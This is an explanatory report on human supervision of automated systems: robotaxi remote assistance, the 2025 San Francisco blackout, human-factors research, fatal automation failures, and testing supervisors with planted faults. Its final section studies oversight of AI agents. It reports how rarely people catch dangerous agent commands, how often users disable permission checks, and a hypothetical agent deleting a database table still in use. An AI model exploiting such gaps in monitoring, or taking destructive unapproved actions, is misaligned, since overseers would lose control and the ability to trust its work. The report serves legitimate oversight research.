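Waymo uses a shared pool of remote assistants. In February 2026, it had about 70 on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars. If every car was out, there was one assistant for every 43 cars, and each car could get at most 70 × 60/3,000 = 1.4 minutes of attention per hour on average. Usually some cars are parked or charging, which leaves more time for the others. Waymo also provided more than 400,000 rides a week, so however many cars were out, the assistants had less than 1.8 minutes per ride, including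 the time of the team that deals with crashes.

If an average request takes 30 seconds of an assistant's time, and assistants should be busy no more than 70% of the time, one assistant can support 43 cars only if each car drives for about half an hour between requests. That sounds achievable, but nobody outside the company can check it, because all seven companies that Senator Markey questioned refused to say how often people help their cars.

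Waymo's letter to Markey argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, since a car usually resolves the problem itself before an assistant responds. But the company could also publish the number of requests that assistants answer. It also calls the figures trade secrets, which is a more believable reason for withholding them, although the public has a stake in the figures because it shares the road with the cars. Motional, another driverless-car company, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and cause only about 6% now. This suggests that its software has improved at getting around obstacles, but it doesn't show that the cars need less help overall, because that share can fall while the total number of interactions rises.

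Staffing also depends on what the assistants do. At Waymo, their tasks range from checking whether a car is clean or occupied to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and the system sends each request to someone certified for that kind of task. A more experienced team in the United States handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. This team also has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a high-speed road at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, staff had used it only in training.

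Tesla's remote staff have more power over the car. They can change its path, nudge it a short distance forward or backward, and reboot its systems. If nothing else works, they can drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, but they may take over only when it is moving at 2 miles per hour or less. Tesla says in its letter that remote driving saves waiting for someone to come and move a stuck car. But driving is Olsen and Wood's example of a task with a fan-out of one, so ten cars that need remote driving at the same time need ten drivers.

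Markey's office also asked how long a signal takes to travel between a car and its remote staff. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds.

| Company | Average one-way delay (ms) | Worst case reported (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo | 150 for US staff, 250 for staff abroad (medians) | none |
| Nuro | 200 | none |
| Motional | 300 from car to staff, 80 from staff to car | none |
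| Zoox | none | 333 |
| Aurora | none | none |
| Tesla | none | none |

The office worries that each company is setting its own safety threshold, since no federal standard exists. The concern is most serious for Tesla, which gave no figure and is the only one of the seven companies whose staff drive cars remotely. At 10 miles per hour, a car travels more than four feet during a 300-millisecond delay. When a stationary car needs advice, the wait for a free assistant matters far more than such a delay.

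About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, where they need a local driver's license but not an American one. Markey's office objects to both the lack of an American license and the longer delay. The license objection seems stronger, because an assistant has to know the road rules where the car is driving to judge an unfamiliar scene. Assistants in the United States can also make mistakes, though, as the school bus error in Austin showed.

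### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power failure affected about a third of San Francisco, and requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights overwhelmed Waymo's assistants. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had introduced these confirmation checks early on as a precaution. They had worked in smaller outages, but the company had not adjusted them for a much larger fleet.

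The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, found that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire.

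City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted the company's management directly. The surge had slowed both the emergency line and Waymo's responses to its cars, so dispatchers who knew which cars were blocking an ambulance couldn't reach anyone who could move them.

Waymo hasn't published how busy its assistants were, but an invented example shows how fast a backlog can grow. Suppose that requests normally occupy 20 of 70 assistants, leaving 50 free. If an outage raises demand tenfold, 200 assistant-hours of work arrive every hour and the assistants can do only 70 of them, so the backlog grows by 130 assistant-hours each hour. If the assistants took requests in order, a car that asked for help at the end of the first hour would wait almost two hours. Even if demand returned to normal after that first hour, the 50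 spare assistants would need 2.6 hours to clear the backlog. Doubling the staff to 140 would still leave the backlog growing by 60 assistant-hours each hour during the outage.

In practice, some cars would solve their problem without an operator's answer, which shortens the queue, while others would get stuck behind waiting cars. Photographs from that evening show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. Smith also speculates that poor sorting of requests could have made the delays spiral beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

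In Fortune (2025), Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. This is fair, because the cars behaved roughly as designed and the company had not prepared for so many of them doing so at once. The danger was also foreseeable. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) had considered what would happen if all American driving were automated and every car that needed a remote driver needed one at the same time. By its figures, there would be 147,000 requests for 19,072 remote drivers.

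Waymo's main remedy is to send information about an outage to the whole fleet. Cars at dark signals then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to a Waymo manager (quoted in Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the invented example, 70 assistants could keep up if the message prevented 72% of the extra requests. This seems possible, because the cars' requests were nearly identical and one answer would do for most of them. Sending the message is also much cheaper than keeping another 130 people on duty who would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

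However, a mistaken message reaches every car at once, and no person looks at the individual intersection any more. The message also covers only one problem. After an earthquake, cars might need help with cracked roads, fallen wires or crowds, and the right response would differ from street to street. They might also be unable to request help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals.

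Waymo also told the city that it had set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first and had given its emergency-line staff more training. Another idea at the March 2026 hearing was to have companies such as DoorDash send people to help stalled cars.

Bilal Mahmood, one of the city supervisors who called the hearing, wants Waymo to hire more assistants and be able to bring in many more during an emergency. City officials want a phone line that someone answers and don't want firefighters to serve as a free towing service. Smith calls for emergency plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed assistants, and for the company to be more open. Some unions and rideshare drivers, who also fear for their jobs, want the cars off the streets altogether, as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports.

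Waymo has disclosed little about its stalled robotaxis. At a January hearing, it told state regulators only that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company argued that the number of stoppages was a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded it. In March it still would not tell the supervisors how long the cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

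More staff would help with a moderate surge, but the example suggests that no affordable number would be enough for a large one. Making the wait less harmful would probably do more good. If a car can park at the curb before it requests help, a two-hour wait is a nuisance for the passenger, but even two minutes can be too long if the car is stopped in an intersection. Smith has argued for years for a minimum standard for what counts as a safe state, and a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't should not meet it.

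A company can also reduce the number of cars before the queue grows too long. Zoox told Markey in a letter that it tracks how busy its assistants are in real time and makes fewer taxis available if necessary. Waymo suspended its service that evening, but its protocol was to take riders to their destinations first. That helped the riders, but every extra trip through the dark streets could add more requests to the queue.

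### What regulators require of remote staff

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on April 28, 2026. Remote assistants need training and certification for their tasks, and they must be able to immobilize a car or bring it to a controlled stop. Remote staff must have held a driver's license for three years, but a foreign license counts, so Waymo can keep using its assistants in the Philippines.

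Since July 1, companies have also had to answer calls from emergency responders within 30 seconds, and whoever answers must know the car's situation. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that local officials can close an area to driverless cars, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave. The department can also limit a company's fleet size, whereas previously it could only suspend or revoke the permit.

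These rules address the 53 minutes on hold more directly than the cause. As the California State Assembly describes them, they set a deadline for answering emergency responders but not for answering the cars, and they set no minimum number of assistants per car. A company could meet the 30-second rule by hiring more people for the emergency line, while its cars waited just as long for help the next time traffic signals went out.

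The new reporting requirement has a similar gap. Companies must report when a car is stuck in a traffic lane, for how long, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. But a car counts as stuck only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, on the spot or remotely. A car that waits 20 minutes for advice and then drives on by itself apparently doesn't count. On that reading, most of the 1,593 stoppages during the blackout would have gone unreported, since people retrieved cars in only about 63 cases.

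Tired assistants are another concern. California limits remote drivers of heavy trucks to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour period, the same limit as for drivers in the cab, but sets no such limit for remote drivers of lighter vehicles. Companies' practices for assistants vary widely. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work.

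Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve maneuvers that it proposes. The law focuses more on what this person must be able to do than on how many vehicles they may supervise. Guidelines issued by China's transport ministry in December 2023 allowed each remote safety operator to cover at most three fully driverless taxis. At that ratio, Waymo's 3,000 cars would need 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. That would be more than enough for the tenfold surge in the example, but most of them would have little to do on a normal day, and people stop paying attention when they aren't busy.

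NASA and Wisk, which is developing a pilotless air taxi, have used the same ratio in a simulation, with one supervisor for three aircraft. Each aircraft can get up to 20 minutes of a person's attention per hour, about 14 times as much as a Waymo car gets when the whole fleet is out. Aircraft need this caution because they can't stop in midair to wait for an answer. Having fewer aircraft per supervisor also limits the longest wait. If bad weather closed a landing site and all three aircraft needed two minutes of help at once, the last would wait four minutes. If 43 cars sharing one assistant all needed two minutes of help at once, the last would wait 84 minutes. A four-minute wait is safe only if the aircraft can circle for that long or land somewhere else without help, and only if the supervisor notices the problem. Cummings and Mitchell's participants often failed to notice problems with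 just four drones.

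## Testing whether the supervisor catches errors

Supervisors may miss most of a machine's mistakes even when a company has hired enough of them, certified them and given each one a stop button. Neither the job description nor the level of automation shows what share of mistakes they catch. The best way to measure this is to plant known errors in their ordinary work and count how many they stop in time.

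### Why people miss errors they are supposed to catch

People who watch automation can lose awareness and skill, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Even an airline crew can miss a growing danger as a result. In February 1985, one engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot kept compensating, so the crew didn't notice how far out of balance the plane was. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the plane rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he regained control.

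Attention also fades when little happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its rare double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call a loss of vigilance.

Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of checking it. It leads people to overlook problems the machine doesn't report, and to follow wrong advice even when other instruments contradict it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested students on a simulated flight task in 1999. Students with a usually reliable aid missed about four in ten of the events it failed to report, while those without an aid missed almost none. A rest break may restore attention, but it does little to reduce an alert person's excessive trust in the machine.

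Steady reliability seems to encourage trust in automation. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people flew a simulator while automation monitored the engines. They caught about 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when its reliability varied. They did much better when monitoring the engines was their only task. These results are a problem for employers, who want reliable machines and supervisors who also do other work.

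In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better machines don't remove the problem. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people to check the automation and take over when it fails. The parts that designers couldn't automate tend to be the hardest. The operator therefore takes over when the task needs more skill than usual, with less practice than operators had before automation. The most successful automation hardly ever needs help, so it may require the largest investment in operator training. Bainbridge's argument implies that supervisors need to practice outside the job.

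### Experiments that take the automation away

Researchers study these effects by making automation fail without warning. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris had people navigate with an expert system, software that recommends or makes decisions. *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* reports that people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide after the system failed. How much control they had kept made a large difference. Endsley and Kiris mainly blame the shift from active to passive thinking. Someone choosing a route has to consider why it is better than the others, but can skip that step when reading a recommendation.

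*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a later experiment that compared ten levels of automation. Thirty students had to eliminate colored boxes before the boxes reached the center of a screen. There were too many to eliminate, so the students also needed a strategy. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the student had to take over from the automation at three random times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen three times and asked the student what was happening.

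After these handovers, students recovered more slowly and dealt with fewer boxes if they had been lining up boxes for the computer to process than if they had been eliminating boxes one at a time by themselves. Kaber and Endsley suggest that the students lining up boxes were concentrating on future boxes and had lost track of the current ones.

Students understood their priorities best when the computer chose the strategy or shared in choosing it, probably because they had less to do. In one arrangement, where the computer both chose the strategy and carried it out, students understood their priorities well but recovered poorly. A supervisor who can explain the situation correctly may therefore still be slow to take over, so a test should measure both understanding and recovery.

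In 2014, Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 such experiments in a meta-analysis. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated the correlation between that ranking and each outcome. A correlation of +1 means the outcome always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average rank correlation with more automation |
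|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tends to make normal work better and easier, but failures worse. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare this to felling trees: "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall."

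The meta-analysis also suggests that the loss is greatest when automation chooses the action rather than only analyzing information. In experiments where it did, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. That figure has strongly influenced design advice, but it appears to come from only two experiments. It is still a good reason to be careful with automated decisions, though it is a weak basis for predicting how a particular operator will perform.

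### Whether the level of automation predicts the result

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that these findings apply to complex work such as running a power plant. Only four of the 18 experiments used people who weren't students, and in one of those, military staff did a task outside their expertise. More automation improved routine performance in one of the four, worsened it in another and made no difference in two. The three of these four that measured awareness found no change in it.

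This criticism of the evidence is fair, but it doesn't show that the opposite is true. Only one of the four experiments, the one with air traffic controllers, measured how people performed after the automation failed, and it found no effect of the level of automation on their performance.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) analyzed an experiment in which crews of licensed nuclear operators followed plant procedures with different amounts of computer help in a full-scale control room simulator. The crews' awareness rose with more automation, and there was no sign of the expected effects on workload or on handling failures.

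Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- A valve in the plant failed, but the computer system that helped the operators kept working.
- The awareness test asked which measurements mattered at a given moment and didn't ask for their current values.
- The operators themselves reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.
- Each condition had only eight crews, which may be too few to detect a difference.
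- The experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't compare good times with bad.

The first objection is the most serious. A working assistant should help people deal with a broken valve, but that is little evidence of what they would do if the assistant gave them a wrong instruction. Wickens and colleagues accept that their evidence includes few real operators and conclude that the question is still open for complex workplaces.

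David Kaber, whose article started this exchange, would keep the levels despite their unreliable predictions. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, his reasons are that designers find the levels handy and researchers have nothing better to offer yet. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019) proposes using levels for the first sketch of a system and other methods later, such as testing prototypes and watching how people use the finished product. Kaber also wants more detailed levels that describe how people respond both when things go well and when they don't.

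Jamieson and Skraaning answer that a convenient model that predicts poorly is dangerous in safety-critical work, and they doubt that more detail would help. They point to several airlines that adopted strict definitions of automation levels and later dropped them, because pilots combine the autopilot's functions in ways that don't fit ordered levels. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

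Jamieson and Skraaning's side of this argument is stronger when a company has to decide whether its own supervisors are good enough. The experiments give good reasons to worry about automation that chooses actions, but even their defenders don't say how often supervisors in a particular control room will catch errors. The company has to measure that itself, and three well-known failures show what can happen when nobody does.

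### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On March 23, 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both men aboard. The crew's display had shown the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, apparently coming toward them. The crew got no reply to their electronic request for identification. The battery also lacked some communications equipment, so they had a poor picture of nearby air traffic. According to the British inquiry, they had about one minute to decide whether to fire. On April 2, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system misclassified the plane as a ballistic missile.

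*The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army report by Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), explains that air defense operators had gone from fighting each target to supervising an automated process. In both Gulf wars, Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in an automatic mode while operators watched. The report attributes the attacks on friendly aircraft to misclassified radar tracks. The system was designed for people to correct such mistakes, but the report warns that the military didn't properly understand what the supervisor's job was or how to prepare people for it.

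The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had one minute to question the system's classification of the aircraft, and they had to rely mainly on the display that showed it. They were fully trained, but the British inquiry found that their training had focused on recognizing threats rather than false alarms. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that Patriot crews had learned to trust the software.

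That trust would have suited a war with heavy missile attacks, but the board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles during a period with about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, the crews would have faced about four false alarms along with the nine real missiles. A crew that always fired would have done well on a test that showed only real missiles.

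### The Uber test car in 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself with one employee behind the wheel. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 360 feet away. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and didn't predict that she would cross the car's path.

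The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then waited one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent needless hard braking, and sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left, too late for anyone to respond. The operator had been looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone, and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

Uber's design relied on the operator to watch the road continuously and brake without any prompt. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's own software was driving, and had removed the second employee from its test cars a few months before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It blamed the actual operator's distraction, which it called a typical effect of automation complacency, and criticized Uber for supervising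 its operators poorly.

Uber could have discovered the problem by reviewing video from the camera that faced the operator, but its managers rarely did. The video showed that she had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip.

Research on ordinary drivers suggests that their awareness of their surroundings depends largely on what they do with the attention that automation frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier studies, found that drivers with automation were less aware of their surroundings than manual drivers if they were busy with other tasks. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed results on whether drivers look away from the road more when partial automation is on. A company therefore can't assume it knows whether its own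 operators will watch the road.

### The school bus in Austin

In the Austin case of January 12, 2026, the car was stopped and the remote assistant had no one-minute limit. The NTSB has not said exactly what the assistant could see or how long the answer took. Three other vehicles had passed the bus by the time the car sent its question, and a fourth passed before the assistant wrongly answered "No". That traffic may have made it look as if the bus wasn't loading, but this is a guess.

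The wording may also have mattered, because the car's single question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" would be correct if either was untrue, so the answer alone doesn't show which part the assistant got wrong. Two separate questions would at least make the error easier to diagnose. The system relied on a person to settle what the software couldn't, and it let the car resume driving after one answer.

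The NTSB appears not to have published its final report as of early December 2026. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected it to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean early 2027 at the soonest. The NTSB is also investigating a similar incident that happened two days later and involved a bus on a special-needs route.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US auto safety regulator, is reviewing whether Waymo's late-2025 software update solved the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. It is unclear how many involved a remote assistant.

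Outsiders found these errors. Koopman points out that the reports come mainly from Austin because its school buses carry cameras that record passing cars. The school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. In a city without such cameras, a remote assistant could make the same mistake every week without the company finding out, unless it tested its assistants.

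### Planting known faults

Airports have tested supervisors this way for years. Software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, and afterward tells the screener whether they caught it. A driverless-taxi company could do something similar by replaying recorded scenes with known answers, in the same format as live requests but with no car waiting. The procedure has five steps:

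1. Choose the errors that matter most, and have several experts agree on the right response to each.
2. Insert them into real work at random times, so that neither the supervisor nor the shift manager can tell when one is coming. Make them look like the real thing.
3. Count an error as caught only if the supervisor responds correctly within the time to intervene.
4. Mix in normal cases too, and record how often the supervisor wrongly stops one.
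5. Record the time of each response, when in the shift it came, and what the supervisor was doing just before.

When testers plant a fault to see whether the supervisor catches it, both the correct and the wrong response must be harmless. For a power plant, the fault belongs in a simulator, because an operator who correctly shuts down a real plant causes a loss.

An average response time can be misleading. A supervisor can average four seconds and still take 15 seconds for one response in twenty, which is too late if harm occurs after ten seconds. It is better to report the share of responses that came in time and how long the slowest ones took.

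The result also depends on how many faults the company plants. If it plants n faults and the supervisor catches k, a good approximation to the 95% range for the true catch rate is

(k + 1.92 ± 1.96·√(k·(n − k)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84).

| Faults planted | Faults caught | Measured catch rate | Likely range of the true catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 20 | 18 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
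| 100 | 90 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 400 | 360 | 90% | 87% to 93% |

A test with ten faults can identify a very poor supervisor, but it is too small to confirm that a supervisor is good. If a check is worthwhile only when the supervisor catches more than half of the errors, a supervisor who catches six out of ten may still fall short, because the true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 83%. Even a supervisor who catches 20 out of 20 could have a true miss rate of about one error in seven.

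Testing whether people get worse during a shift takes more faults. A company needs about 100 faults in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share caught from 90% in the first two hours to 75% in the last two. Twelve assistants who each get one fault early and one late would reach that number in about nine shifts. This calculation treats every fault as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if a few weak assistants account for most of the misses.

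### How the test can mislead

Planting too many faults in a test makes supervisors look better than they are. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If a remote assistant sees a real trap once in a thousand requests, a training session in which every third request is a trap will overstate how reliably the assistant catches traps on the job.

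Collecting enough results is slow when faults are planted at a realistic rate, but pooling results across assistants helps. If ten assistants each answer 200 requests a shift, including one planted fault each, the company collects 100 results in ten shifts. The planted faults are still more common than many real ones, so the measured catch rate is probably somewhat too high. Planting faults may also keep people alert, which is helpful, but the result may no longer hold if the company stops.

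A more basic limit is that testers can plant only the errors they have thought of. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) sorts automation errors into classes to help instructors design training scenarios, and testers could use the same classes to avoid planting many versions of the same fault. They could also draw on real incidents and near misses. Waymo, for instance, now has many recordings of stopped school buses. But a high catch rate on familiar faults doesn't guarantee a high catch rate on new ones.

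Supervisors may also resent the test, especially if managers use it to punish them. Uber could have disciplined its operator for looking at her phone, but the next operator would still have been alone in the car with the same dull task. When several good supervisors miss the same fault, the cause is more likely to be the display or the procedure than the supervisors.

### What improves the catch rate

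Training helps most clearly when it includes failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with a decision aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although still not thoroughly enough. Letting people catch a machine making a mistake is probably more effective than telling them it can make one. Training also has to cover how the machine works. *What Do We Tell the Drivers* (Casner and Hutchins, 2019) draws on aviation, where pilots needed to know more about their automation than expected, and where the automation sometimes distracted them.

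The evidence for rotating operators is strongest for tasks that involve watching for rare signals. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest largely kept up their initial performance. EU rules similarly limit airport screeners, who normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time. Rotation probably matters less for remote assistants, who answer a stream of questions, than for people watching a screen where little happens. Rotation also creates handovers, and each new operator needs time to understand the situation.

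Giving people back part of the task can help too. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, ten minutes of manual control improved people's later detection of automation failures. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) found that people responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has reviewed systems that adjust the amount of automation during operation, for example when performance drops or workload rises. It describes them as a promising remedy for lost awareness, complacency and fading skills. Manual practice is easier to arrange for a pilot than for a remote assistant, whose company may have deliberately removed any way for the assistant to drive the car.

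The evidence on displays is less consistent. According to NASA course slides, showing what the automation is doing can reduce the problems that follow a failure. In Seppelt and Lee's 2007 driving simulator study, a continuous display of what the cruise control was doing helped drivers respond when it reached its limits. But the 2014 meta-analysis found no clear effect of displays, perhaps because it included too few experiments to detect one. Cummings and Mitchell's drone operators did worse with a display that recommended schedule changes. A company that installs a new display should therefore plant the same kinds of faults before and after, and go back to the old one if the catch rate falls.

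## Supervising AI agents and deciding when to review them less

People who supervise AI agents approve almost every action the agents submit, and in one large test they stopped only about one in seven planted dangerous commands. Reviewing an agent less can therefore be reasonable, but only after a long enough run of correct results, checked by people who would have noticed errors. The length needed depends mainly on the stakes.

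### Four ways to supervise an agent

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to speed up a web page. The agent reads the code, edits three files, runs the tests, and then deletes a database table that looks unused. The programmer can supervise this work in four ways, and many products combine them.

| Form of supervision | What the person does | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Reads every edit or command before it runs | The agent waits |
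| Approving a plan | Reads the list of steps once, then accepts or rejects it | The agent waits before it starts |
| Interrupting | Watches the work and stops or redirects it | The agent carries on |
| Automated screening | Sets the rules and deals with blocked actions | Software lets some actions run and blocks others |

Approving each action separately gives the programmer a chance to save the table, but the command may come after dozens of harmless ones. A plan is quicker to review and shows what each step is for, like the routes that Perseverance's team checks before a drive. However, it may list only "remove unused tables", without showing that the agent has picked a table the billing department still uses. Interrupting the agent suits edits that someone can reverse, but the table would be gone before anyone could press a key. Screening is fast enough to stop the deletion if the software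 can identify the table as important.

An agent can also stop and ask a question, as a Waymo car does, but only if it detects that it needs help.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) classify agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that a developer chooses an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A developer could require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, and let a much weaker one run alone on a simple, well-defined job. On this view, a better model doesn't automatically justify less supervision.

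### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and agents other companies built on its models. At the time, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

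Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they shift from approving actions beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the pattern could have other causes. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, since those who didn't had less reason to keep using it.

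The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many mistakes users catch. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or a correction, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in only about 3% of turns. Nobody knows how many turns needed correcting, so a rate this low could mean that users supervise carefully and the agent makes few mistakes, or that they miss many of its mistakes.

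Anthropic uses these findings to argue against laws that would require a person to approve every action. It expects such laws to cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and would rather ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. The company sells agents, so it benefits if regulators agree. Its February data don't show whether people intervene effectively, because they don't include the errors people missed.

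### Why complexity is not the same as stakes

For agents built by other companies, Anthropic estimated that people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code. On complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws, the figure was 67%. Claude made these estimates from the record of each action and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

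A task's complexity is how hard it is and how many steps it takes, while its stakes are how bad an error would be. Lighter supervision of complex tasks therefore doesn't show that people watch least where errors matter most. An agent might take thousands of steps to write a compiler on an isolated computer, where a failure wastes only time, whereas a one-line command can delete a customer database. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) similarly points out that a short command may affect a live bank or hospital.

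A check is worthwhile when p·d·L > c. Stakes determine the loss (L), while complexity mostly changes the chance of an error (p) and the resources needed for the check (c). Complexity can also lower the catch rate (d), because mistakes are harder to spot in a long piece of work.

Anthropic had Claude score groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 on risk and, separately, on autonomy. A high autonomy score means the agent appeared to act without explicit human instructions.

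| Group of actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing fixes in live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Retrieving a medical record is simple, but it got one of the higher risk scores. The low score for cryptocurrency trading is harder to believe, although some of the trades may have been simulated. The scores are more useful for comparing actions than for judging a single action.

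Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but in a sample of nearly a million that is about 8,000. A person's attention would probably be most valuable for these actions, and the averages of 87% and 67% don't show whether they received it.

### What people stop and what software stops

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts about a single action but reject 39% of the plans Claude submits.

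People who approve 97% of commands may still be reading them. If 99 out of 100 commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, rather than because it is dangerous. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with a plan, which requires one decision about the whole task rather than dozens about fragments of it.

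Many users also avoid the prompts, for much the same reason that factory workers bypass machine guards. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

To measure the catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The researchers then gave the same commands to the automated check.

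| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

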